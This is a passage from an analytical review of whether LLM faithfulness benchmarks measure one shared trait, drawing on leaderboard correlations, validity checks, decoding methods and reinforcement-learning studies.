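The wording of the prompts may matter too. When Hong and colleagues reworded the prompts for two Llama 2 models, scores varied by only about a point, but they tried this on two factuality tests and no faithfulness tests.

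### How closely the rankings agree

Hong and colleagues do not report rank correlations, but their scores are enough to calculate them. The table gives Spearman's correlation for each pair of tests across the 20 models.

| | CNN/DailyMail | RACE | SQuAD 2.0 | MemoTrap | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 0.41 | 0.45 | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| CNN/DailyMail | | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.39 | −0.05 |
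| RACE | | | 0.21 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | | | | −0.40 | −0.03 |
| MemoTrap | | | | | −0.32 |

The average of the 15 correlations is 0.09, so a model's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on another. With 20 unrelated models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.45 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. Many of these models are versions of one another, so the real threshold is probably higher. Only two pairs of tests are clearly past 0.45. RACE and IFEval tend to rank models in a similar order, while RACE and MemoTrap tend to rank them in opposite orders.

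SOLAR and Orca, the two models that scored 0 or 1 on both CNN/DailyMail and SQuAD 2.0, strongly affect some of these correlations. Without them, the correlation between RACE and SQuAD 2.0 rises from 0.21 to 0.51, and the one between XSum and CNN/DailyMail rises from 0.41 to 0.55. The two reading tests may therefore agree with each other more than the full table suggests, and so may the two summarisation tests. However, the correlation between CNN/DailyMail and SQuAD 2.0 falls from 0.20 to −0.09 when the two models are removed.

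RACE and MemoTrap still correlate negatively (−0.56) without these two models. This conflict is also the easiest to explain, because small models do poorly at reading comprehension but have memorised few proverbs to repeat by mistake on MemoTrap.

### Model families and instruction tuning

Hong and colleagues also rescaled the scores to a common range and used a clustering program to group models with similar results across all 15 tests. Models from the same family, such as Llama 2 or BLOOM, mostly ended up together, whether or not they were instruction-tuned. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because models in a family generally share a design and training data.

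The pattern has exceptions. In the chart, which orders the models by cluster, the smallest BLOOM and GPT-Neo models are side by side, and Vicuna, a model built from Llama 2, is among the Mistral models. Six of the 15 tests measure factuality, so the clusters also partly reflect the models' factual knowledge.

Hong and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models have higher faithfulness scores than their base models. This is true in five of their seven comparisons. OpenHermes-2.5 (+5.3) and Mistral-7B-Instruct (+4.6), both versions of Mistral-7B, gained the most. The score fell by 0.8 for Vicuna and by 2.5 for Zephyr, another version of Mistral-7B, which was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

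Scores on the individual tests show a different pattern from the average. In the next table, the first column of figures shows the base model's scores as percentages, and the other columns show each tuned version's change in points.

| Test | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OpenHermes-2.5 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 5 | +16 | +17 | +12 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 9 | +19 | +22 | +18 |
| RACE | 41 | +1 | +4 | +5 |
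| SQuAD 2.0 | 34 | −1 | −27 | −3 |
| MemoTrap | 39 | +21 | +12 | +6 |
| IFEval | 16 | +14 | +14 | −7 |
| NQ-Swap | 69 | −14 | +1 | −29 |
| FaithDial | 79 | −9 | +5 | −20 |
| HaluEval-QA | 54 | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| Faithfulness score (all nine) | 38.6 | +4.6 | +5.3 | −2.5 |
| Average of the first six | 24.0 | +11.7 | +7.0 | +5.2 |

Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 4.6 points higher than its base model overall but 14 points lower on NQ-Swap, the test that most directly measures whether a model answers from the passage rather than from memory. Much of the overall gain came from ROUGE-L, on which the base model scored only 5 for XSum and 9 for CNN/DailyMail. A program that copies sentences from the article scores well above that, so tuning may simply have taught the model to produce a proper summary.

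The ranking also depends on which tests are averaged. Zephyr is worse than its base model on the leaderboard's nine-test average, but better on the average of the six tests alone. OpenHermes-2.5 is ahead of Mistral-7B-Instruct on the nine-test average but behind it on the six-test average.

Results can conflict even on a single dataset. Hong and colleagues scored the summaries of eight models with FactKB, an automatic factuality checker. On XSum, Llama-2-13B-chat had a higher ROUGE-L than its base model, 17 against 13, but a much lower FactKB score, 49 against 77. Hong and colleagues left FactKB out of the main results, partly because it rated Llama-2-13B below the smaller Llama-2-7B on XSum, contrary to their other findings. That is a weak reason, because leaving out a measure that conflicts with the others makes the results look more consistent than the full evidence is.

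Hong and colleagues also suggest that instruction tuning may make models more faithful but less factual. Their results only weakly support this, because the two scores moved in opposite directions in only three of the seven comparisons.

### Model size

Larger models had higher faithfulness scores in every family, but the gains were small. BLOOM's score rose 4.1 points between 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, and Llama 2's rose 1.8 points between 7 billion and 13 billion.

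The gains are small because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. Between the smallest and largest BLOOM models, the NQ-Swap score rose by 26 points and the MemoTrap score fell by 23. GPT-Neo's scores changed similarly between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, rising by 28 points on NQ-Swap and falling by 24 on MemoTrap.

NQ-Swap and MemoTrap both use prompts that conflict with something the model may have memorised, yet larger models did better on NQ-Swap and worse on MemoTrap. Hong and colleagues attribute the small gains in faithfulness to larger models knowing more and so depending less on the context. This explanation fits the MemoTrap result but not the NQ-Swap result.

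The tests probably rank models differently because each rewards something besides faithfulness. To score on NQ-Swap, a model must find a name in a passage and copy it exactly, which very small models often can't do. A model can pass MemoTrap because it doesn't know the proverb. This also explains why Longpre and colleagues found that larger T5 models relied more on memory. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, which removes most of the effect of poor reading.

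### Averaging scores with different spreads

When a leaderboard takes a plain average of test scores, each test affects the ranking in proportion to how far apart the models' scores on it are. The table shows this with invented scores for three models. ROUGE-L is on a scale from 0 to 100, like the accuracies.

| | XSum (ROUGE-L) | RACE (accuracy) | MemoTrap (accuracy) | Plain average | Average after rescaling |
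|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 | 46 | 40 | 36.7 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 20 | 42 | 55 | 39.0 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 16 | 38 | 70 | 41.3 | 0.33 |
| Gap between best and worst | 8 | 8 | 30 | | |

Model A scores highest on XSum and RACE, but its MemoTrap score alone puts it last on the unweighted average. It leads Model C by 8 points on both XSum and RACE but trails it by 30 on MemoTrap, so its average is (30 − 8 − 8)/3 = 4.7 points lower.

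The last column uses scores rescaled so that the worst model on each test gets 0 and the best gets 1. Model A then scores 1, 1 and 0, and the order reverses. But rescaling gives full weight to a test even when all the models are nearly equal on it and the differences are mostly noise. The result also depends on which models are in the comparison.

The spreads on the real leaderboard are about as uneven. The gap between the best and worst of the 20 models was 57 points on NQ-Swap and 40 on MemoTrap, but only 20 on XSum and 18 on RACE. Moving from worst to best on RACE would raise a model's faithfulness score by just two points.

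A formatting failure can matter far more. SOLAR shared the top score on IFEval and beat most models on RACE, but it scored almost zero on CNN/DailyMail and SQuAD 2.0 and only 13% on NQ-Swap. Its nine scores average about 30, below the 32.1 of GPT-Neo-125M, which has about one-eightieth as many parameters.

The method of averaging makes less difference for the best models. OpenHermes-2.5, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-13B-chat rank first, second and third with either method.

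### Convergent and discriminant validity

Social scientists use two checks to decide whether a questionnaire measures what its name suggests, and both apply to tests of faithfulness. A measure has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with other measures of the same concept, and discriminant validity if it correlates less strongly with measures of different concepts. A good faithfulness test should therefore rank models much as other faithfulness tests do, and its ranking should be less similar to those from tests of knowledge or mathematics.

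The low correlations between the six faithfulness tests are a failure of convergence. The leaderboard also allows a check of discrimination because it includes True-False, a factuality test in which the model judges whether a statement such as "The giant anteater uses walking for locomotion" is true, with no passage to be faithful to. Across the 20 models, RACE has a correlation of 0.90 with True-False, far higher than with any of the other five faithfulness tests. IFEval also correlates slightly more with True-False (0.69) than with RACE (0.65), the faithfulness test it correlates with most.

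RACE therefore ranked these models almost exactly as a test of general knowledge did. One reason may be that models can answer many RACE questions without the passage. Another is that some models are better than others at most tasks, which would raise their scores on both tests even if every RACE answer came from the passage.

### A study of 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these two checks on a much larger scale. They ran 53 instruction-tuned models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety. The models range from Llama 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash. The benchmarks included XSum and CNN/DailyMail but not RACE, SQuAD 2.0, MemoTrap or IFEval, and faithfulness was not one of the concepts.

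Desai and colleagues labelled each benchmark with the concept it claims to measure. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks, and compared pairs that shared a concept with pairs that did not.

They first removed eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four, the best model scored only slightly higher than the median model. On the other four, models seemed to lose marks for the format of their answers. For example, bAbI, a set of short puzzles, came with an instruction to reply in a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 items needed a two-word answer such as "west north", and 47 of the models scored zero on those items. SQuAD 2.0 in EleutherAI's program has much the same fault, and a similar screen might well have excluded it.

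Apart from summarisation, pairs of the remaining capability benchmarks that tested the same concept correlated no more strongly on average than pairs that tested different concepts. A model's rank on a reading comprehension benchmark predicted its rank in reasoning or knowledge about as well as it predicted its rank on another comprehension benchmark.

Desai and colleagues found a similar result when they analysed individual questions. They estimated each model's ability and used it to predict which questions the model would get right. If two benchmarks measure different things, giving each model a separate ability score for each benchmark should improve the predictions. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, separate scores improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

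Only summarisation separated from the other capabilities. Models that did well on its two benchmarks, XSum and CNN/DailyMail, did not necessarily do well elsewhere. Summarising may be a distinct skill, but the scoring may also be responsible. Desai and colleagues scored both datasets, and no others, with ROUGE-2, which counts the two-word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. A model that happens to write like a news website would therefore score higher on these two datasets and nowhere else. The analysis of individual questions can't settle which explanation is right, because it covers only benchmarks with right or wrong answers.

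Neither explanation would make the two datasets good measures of faithfulness. Bang and colleagues observe that summarisation has become a less challenging test of hallucination for many advanced models, yet both datasets passed Desai and colleagues' check that the best models were clearly ahead of the middle ones. Both findings can hold if the models' summaries differ more in wording than in accuracy, because ROUGE can still give models different scores when nearly all their summaries are faithful.

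### The effect of a shared scoring format

Two benchmarks can also agree because they use the same measurement method. To test this, Desai and colleagues sorted the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests) into three formats: multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by an LLM judge. They then used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format.

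Format and concept both mattered, but format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When format was reduced to two categories, LLM judge and everything else, its coefficient was 0.526 and concept had no significant effect.

This result is less general than it sounds because format and concept overlap heavily in these three groups. LLM judges marked all but one of the refusal benchmarks and no others, so the regression has few cases for separating the effect of format from that of concept.

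The study's results on bias are better evidence. Some benchmarks measure both racial and gender bias, so the type of bias changes while the test design stays the same. Scores for the two types of bias within one benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same type in different benchmarks, with an average difference of 0.72 between the correlations. In these results, the test's design clearly affected scores more than the type of bias it was meant to measure.

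The six faithfulness tests use four kinds of scoring: word overlap, a choice between given options, exact match, and a program that checks constraints. If scoring format has a similar effect on them, XSum and CNN/DailyMail should agree partly because both use ROUGE-L, and RACE and MemoTrap should agree partly because both use given options. The leaderboard's results fit the first prediction only loosely and contradict the second, since RACE and MemoTrap disagreed more than any other pair. A shared format evidently can't outweigh small models' advantage on MemoTrap.

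BBQ, one of the bias benchmarks, also resembles a faithfulness test. An item might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together and ask who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable", as it would be for an unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0. BBQ's accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Similarly, a model may answer an unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 question because it fails to notice that the information is missing, not because it prefers its own knowledge.

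The main findings do not depend on the older models. Desai and colleagues repeated nine of their comparisons separately for models released before and after October 2024, and eight held in both groups. In the version with two categories, the advantage of format over concept was larger among the newer models. None of the nine comparisons tested whether summarisation still ranked models differently from the other tests.

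### IFEval and other benchmarks

*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence on IFEval. It tested 11 models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill series on 15 benchmarks in three groups, and used Kendall's correlation to compare the model rankings within each group. IFEval's group also contains IFBench, EQ-Bench (a test of emotional intelligence), and two tests of expert knowledge, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

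| Benchmark | Correlation with IFEval, as published | Recalculated from the published scores |
|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| IFBench | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| SuperGPQA | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The published correlations do not match the scores in the paper's appendix, as the last column shows. The paper also gives IFEval's average correlation as 0.75 in one place and 0.69 in another, and only 0.69 matches the four published correlations. Either way, IFEval correlates with a test of emotional intelligence at least as strongly as with IFBench, which was built to measure the same skill.

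Qian and colleagues did not compare IFEval with reading tests, but they list scores for DROP, in which models answer questions about a paragraph, often by counting or calculating. Those scores give a correlation of 0.77 between IFEval and DROP, the same as between IFEval and MMLU-Pro. Models that follow format instructions better therefore also tend to read better and know more.

These correlations are much higher than most on the Hallucinations Leaderboard, probably because of the choice of models. Qian and colleagues picked two or three sizes from each series, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest model in a series usually beats the smallest on every benchmark. Qwen2.5-72B scored 86.6% on IFEval, compared with 41.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the gaps on the other benchmarks were also wide. The rankings could agree much less among models of similar ability.

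High agreement between two tests is therefore weak evidence that both measure faithfulness, since general ability alone could produce it. Desai and colleagues, whose own analysis has this limitation, suggest estimating each model's general ability from its results on many benchmarks, then subtracting the score that this ability predicts on each test from the model's actual score. If models that beat their predicted score on one faithfulness test also tended to beat it on the others, the tests would have something in common beyond general ability. This would require reliable scores for the same models on all six tests, but the only set covering all six includes the near-zero results of SOLAR and Orca.

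## Do methods that raise the score on one test raise it on the others?

Models on a leaderboard differ in size, knowledge, training and faithfulness, so it is hard to tell why their scores on two tests disagree. A clearer check is to modify one model and see which of its scores change. If the tests measured a single trait, a method that strengthened that trait should raise every score.

Instruction tuning raised some leaderboard scores and lowered others, but it also changes much else about a model. Several research groups have tried methods aimed directly at faithfulness, mostly to improve models rather than to study the tests. None of the studies below used RACE or SQuAD 2.0, two of the six tests.

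### Context-aware decoding

Decoding is the process of choosing each token of a response from the probabilities that a model gives. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, which changes this process but leaves the model itself alone. At each step, a program runs the model once with the supplied context and once without it, then favours tokens that the context made more likely. If p₁ is a token's probability with the context and p₀ its probability without it, the token's new score is

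p₁ × (p₁/p₀)^α

The program then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. The setting α controls the strength of the effect, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for tests in which the context conflicts with memory.

In their example, a document says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the question is how many times Argentina has won. LLaMA answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date. The table shows this choice with invented probabilities and α = 1, which makes the score p₁²/p₀.

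| Next token | With the document (p₁) | Without it (p₀) | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.155 |
| Three | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 0.795 |
| Four | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The same arithmetic can turn a correct answer into a wrong one when the passage agrees with the model's memory. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.9 with or without the passage, while the passage raises a wrong answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. The right answer scores 0.9²/0.9 = 0.9 and the wrong one scores 0.1²/0.01 = 1.0, so the wrong one becomes slightly more likely.

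Lee and colleagues report an example from Llama-3.1-8B. A passage said that the United States won Olympic hockey gold in 1960 and 1980, and the question asked for the year of a win. The model answered "1960" with ordinary decoding but "not provided" with context-aware decoding.

### Later decoding methods

In *DeCoRe*, Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024) contrast a model with a copy whose "retrieval heads", the components that copy material from the prompt, are switched off. They looked for these heads by hiding an answer in a long unrelated text and recording which components copied it. The copy's probabilities replace p₀ in the formula. In the main version, α rises when the model is less certain about the next token.

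They compared DeCoRe with context-aware decoding and four other methods:

- Contrastive decoding contrasts a large model with a smaller one.
- DoLa contrasts a model's final layer with its earlier layers.
- Activation decoding adjusts predictions according to how sharply the middle layers respond to the context.
- Inference-time intervention shifts a model's internal activity in directions associated with true answers, which it learns from labelled examples.

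Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, use a simpler method that adds a bonus to every token that occurs in the source text. They adapted this from watermarking, which favours a chosen set of tokens so that a program can later recognise machine-written text. The first of three versions uses a fixed bonus. The second increases the bonus when the context changes the model's predictions more, and the third also gives more of it to tokens that seem relevant at that point in the response.

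Lee and colleagues noticed that removing the passage, as context-aware decoding does, also changes the instruction that refers to it. Their factorised contrastive decoding treats the two separately:

s = ℓ + γ_D(ℓ − ℓ_D) + γ_E(ℓ − ℓ_E)

ℓ is a token's log-probability with the full prompt. ℓ_D is its log-probability when the prompt tells the model to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, and ℓ_E is its log-probability when the prompt contains a passage from another question. The researchers set γ_D to 1 and γ_E to 0.5.

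They chose different strengths for the passage and the instruction because the two affect the models' predictions differently. Swapping the passage changed predictions about 22 times as much as reversing the instruction. But when the passage agreed with the model's memory, the instruction's effect fell by 59% and the passage's by 31%, so amplifying the instruction should do less harm on ordinary passages.

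### Gains and losses

The table shows changes in points compared with ordinary decoding, except in the last row. That row compares the second version of Context-Fidelity Boosting with context-aware decoding, because Zhang, Ye and colleagues do not report results for ordinary decoding. The last column covers similar questions with unaltered passages. A dash means the researchers did not report that test.

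| Method and model | XSum, ROUGE-L | XSum, FactKB | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | MemoTrap | IFEval | NQ-Swap | Unaltered passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding, LLaMA-30B | +3.3 | +18.7 | +6.0 | +24.8 | – | +28.1 | +10.2 |
| Context-aware decoding, FLAN-T5-11B | +0.6 | +5.2 | +1.7 | +6.7 | – | +4.1 | −3.0 |
| Context-aware decoding, Llama-3-8B | −1.1 | +19.6 | – | – | – | +13.6 | +0.2 |
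| Context-aware decoding, average of six models | – | – | – | +3.1 | – | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| DeCoRe, Llama-3-8B | −0.5 | +18.5 | – | +10.5 | −1.9 | +5.5 | +1.0 |
| DeCoRe, Llama-3-70B | −0.5 | +4.2 | – | +7.1 | +1.1 | +3.7 | +1.6 |
| DoLa, Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | +0.9 | – | −1.2 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Activation decoding, Llama-3-8B | −0.1 | +0.9 | – | −0.1 | −2.6 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Inference-time intervention, Llama-3-8B | −6.7 | −13.3 | – | −5.4 | −17.9 | −9.5 | −13.5 |
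| Contrastive decoding, Llama-3-70B | +0.3 | −6.6 | – | +1.0 | −5.7 | −7.7 | −5.3 |
| Factorised contrastive decoding, average of six models | – | – | – | +6.7 | – | +8.0 | +0.3 |
| Context-Fidelity Boosting, Llama-3-8B, against context-aware decoding | −0.3 | +21.1 | +0.9 | – | – | −23.6 | +6.3 |

The first two rows come from Shi and colleagues. The other Llama 3 rows, except the last, come from Gema and colleagues, and the six-model averages come from Lee and colleagues. These groups scored answers differently, so the directions of the changes can be compared more reliably than their sizes.

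Scores on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap mostly moved together. Context-aware decoding raised both in all eight models that Shi and colleagues tried, and DeCoRe and factorised contrastive decoding also raised both. But on the Hallucinations Leaderboard, larger models did better on NQ-Swap and worse on MemoTrap. Since decoding methods don't change a model's size or knowledge, both scores seem to depend on how much weight a model gives the prompt over its memory, though differences in size hide this on the leaderboard.

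For XSum, two scores for the same summaries often moved in opposite directions. DeCoRe and context-aware decoding raised Llama 3's FactKB scores but slightly lowered its ROUGE-L. This could happen if the methods removed unsupported details that the reference summaries also contain. DeCoRe did not improve ROUGE-L at either model size, or IFEval for the smaller model, although Gema and colleagues write that it improves the base models on all tasks.

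The IFEval changes are too small to mean much. The 8-billion-parameter model passed ten fewer of the 541 prompts with DeCoRe, and the 70-billion-parameter model passed six more. A version of DeCoRe that takes less compute, using a smaller model in place of the damaged copy, raised the 70-billion-parameter model's MemoTrap score by 4 points but lowered its IFEval score by 16.

Even within DeCoRe, the best number of retrieval heads to switch off depends on the test. As Gema and colleagues switched off more heads in the copy, scores tended to rise on MemoTrap and FactKB but fall on IFEval and NQ-Swap. They suggest that IFEval needs a different mechanism, because following an instruction to use a letter a certain number of times may not involve copying.

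Context-Fidelity Boosting shows a sharper trade-off. On CNN/DailyMail, its best version beat every other method on both ROUGE-L and FactKB for all three models tested. Results on XSum were mixed. With Mistral-7B, context-aware decoding had the higher ROUGE-L (16.6 against 14.8), but Context-Fidelity Boosting had the higher FactKB score (56.0 against 39.2). Context-Fidelity Boosting gives a bonus to words in the article, which encourages copying, and copying helps more on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum.

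On NQ-Swap, the same method trailed both context-aware decoding and AdaCAD, a variant that adjusts the strength of context-aware decoding automatically. The next table compares the accuracy of the best version of Context-Fidelity Boosting with that of AdaCAD. In NQ-Synth, the passage agrees with what the model learned in training.

| Model | NQ-Swap: boosting | NQ-Swap: AdaCAD | NQ-Synth: boosting | NQ-Synth: AdaCAD |
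|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.1 | 73.8 | 60.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 26.0 | 74.2 | 64.0 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.9 | 86.5 | 73.4 | 48.4 |

Which method looks more faithful depends on whether the passage contradicts the model's memory. Zhang, Ye and colleagues conclude that boosting suits passages that add to what a model knows, and that suppressing memory works better in a direct conflict. Without results for ordinary decoding, it is unclear whether boosting helped at all on NQ-Swap. Figures from other studies can't replace the missing results, because Llama-3-8B with context-aware decoding scored 58% in this study and 74% in Gema and colleagues' study.

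Human raters gave the third version of Context-Fidelity Boosting 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness and AdaCAD 4.03. They rated 100 examples from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from NQ-Swap, but the study reports only a combined score. Given the low accuracy on NQ-Swap, the summaries may account for most of the difference.

Factorised contrastive decoding comes closest to raising scores on every test. Besides the gains in the first table, it raised average scores on FaithEval's counterfactual passages from 63.6 to 70.0 and on the first version of SQuAD from 84.5 to 86.4. On FaithEval's unanswerable passages, it raised the share of correct "unknown" replies from 44.1% to 50.0%. Context-aware decoding scored higher on the counterfactual passages (73.7), but on unaltered passages it gave wrong answers to 7.1% of the questions that ordinary decoding got right, compared with 3.7% for the factorised method.

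This is the best evidence in these studies for a shared trait, but it has limits. Lee and colleagues chose the strengths so that the method would do well on both altered and unaltered passages. For MemoTrap they needed a different contrast, with a prompt that asks for the memorised ending. They did not test the method on summaries or IFEval, and it takes about three times as long as ordinary decoding.

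### Training models to answer or abstain

Training can change a model more than decoding can. Zhang, Peng and colleagues built PFaithBench, which pairs each question with a sufficient and an insufficient passage, and used the same design to train models by reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many responses and learns from a numerical reward. When the passage was insufficient, the model earned +1 for abstaining and −1 for answering. When the passage was sufficient, it earned +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining.

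Raising the share of training examples with sufficient passages generally increased over-answering, and lowering it increased over-abstention. When every example had a sufficient passage, both Llama models answered all the unanswerable questions. Strict accuracy, which requires a model to handle both versions of a question correctly, fell to zero when no example had a sufficient passage and was highest with a roughly even mix.

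Llama-3.1-8B learned to abstain when trained only on insufficient passages and to answer everything when trained only on sufficient ones. Its IFEval scores were almost the same in both cases, at 78.8% and 78.4% respectively.

The source of the examples also mattered. In one experiment, the answerable questions required several passages and the unanswerable ones came from SQuAD. In another, the researchers reversed the sources. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's error rates as percentages.

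| Training data | Several passages: over-answering | Several passages: over-abstention | SQuAD: over-answering | SQuAD: over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.6 | 6.5 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
| Answerable questions with several passages, unanswerable ones from SQuAD | 63.4 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 61.7 |
| Answerable questions from SQuAD, unanswerable ones with several passages | 3.3 | 95.6 | 83.2 | 1.0 |
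| Both versions of every question | 18.1 | 10.6 | 13.6 | 7.7 |

With mismatched sources, the model seems to have learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking whether the passage contained the answer. The model in the second row would get a nearly perfect score on a test with only unanswerable SQuAD questions. It also had the highest IFEval score of the four models, 80.3%, compared with 77.8% for the model trained on both versions of every question.

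Training on both versions also helped with passages that contradict a model's memory, although the training data did not target such conflicts. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 47.0% on counterfactual passages, but by only about one point on the matching true passages. This suggests that checking whether a passage is sufficient is related to following it over memory. The other three models provide weaker evidence. The two Qwen3 models gained less than four points on counterfactual passages, and Llama-3.2-3B gained 28 points on both kinds, so it may just have become better at answering in general.

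### Rewarding answers and rewarding reasoning

A model can also reach a correct answer through statements that the passage doesn't support. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this in small reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave faithful answers to 67% of questions about news articles, but every sentence of its reasoning was faithful in only 6% of cases. This measure is harsh, because one irrelevant remark can make a whole response count as unfaithful. Counting only the steps that mattered to the answer raised the figure to 39%.

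Nie and colleagues compared two kinds of reinforcement learning. The first rewarded only correct answers. The second, FaithRL, also used the detector HHEM to check each sentence of the reasoning. If HHEM flagged a sentence, the program cut the response at that point and had the model write a new continuation from the supported part, so that training could compare the two continuations. The researchers also penalised repetition, because a model could otherwise earn rewards by writing supported sentences that add nothing.

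The table gives averages over five question-answering datasets, including the first version of SQuAD. "Faithful" is the percentage of answers that an LLM judge considered supported by the passage, and "accuracy" is the F1 score for overlap with the accepted answers.

| Model | Before training: faithful / accuracy | Reward for correct answers only: faithful / accuracy | FaithRL: faithful / accuracy |
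|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

Rewarding only correct answers moved accuracy and faithfulness in opposite directions for all three models. On SQuAD alone, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 73.5 to 76.9 while its share of faithful answers fell from 93.4% to 79.6%. Accuracy on a reading test can therefore rise while faithfulness falls, at least as an LLM judge measures it. The DeepSeek model instead became less accurate and more faithful. Its drop in accuracy is odd because the training rewarded correct answers, but F1 also penalises extra words, so its answers may have become longer rather than worse.

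The DeepSeek model's reasoning also became less faithful during this training, although its answers became more faithful. FaithRL improved both, and its gains in the table show that accuracy and faithfulness can rise together. But all five datasets consist of questions about passages, so the study can't show whether the gains extend to summaries, MemoTrap or IFEval.

### One trait or several?

The results fit a trait shared by only some of the six tests better than a single trait behind them all. Methods that make a model rely more on its prompt usually raise scores when the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training, but they do not reliably raise scores on IFEval, ROUGE-L or unaltered passages.

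A drop on one test does not prove that the test measures something separate, because the method may have damaged the model in other ways. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, points out that a deliberately weakened prediction may lack ordinary language ability as well as the unwanted bias. Contrasting another prediction with it can then have effects unrelated to faithfulness. Large interventions can also make the text much worse. ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail fell from 35.8 to 4.5 when Zhang, Ye and colleagues removed one component from the third version of Context-Fidelity Boosting.

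Side effects can also make scores rise or fall together. Lee and colleagues found that Mistral-7B often answered in full sentences and that every decoding method they tested shortened its answers, which can raise F1 without making the answers more faithful. Factorised contrastive decoding still did best when they left Mistral out. Inference-time intervention lowered every score for Llama-3-8B in the first table of gains and losses. It also lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answered without a passage, from 57% to 48%, so general damage to the model is a simpler explanation for the lower scores than the loss of one shared trait.

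For a more specific test, Gema and colleagues used the damaged copies of Llama-3-8B on their own. Switching off ten retrieval heads lowered TriviaQA accuracy by less than one point, so the model's general knowledge was almost intact. NQ-Swap fell by 18 points, FactKB on XSum by 11 and IFEval by 8. But MemoTrap rose by 1.5 points and ROUGE-L by 0.6, when both should have fallen if all the tests depended on the same ability to use the prompt.

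Switching off 100 attention heads at random raised MemoTrap from 64% to 72% on average, but lowered TriviaQA from 57% to 47% and IFEval from 70% to 49%. MemoTrap probably rose because the model had become worse at recalling the memorised endings. A gain on MemoTrap is therefore more convincing when the model's knowledge stays the same, as with DeCoRe, which changed TriviaQA accuracy by only 0.2 points.
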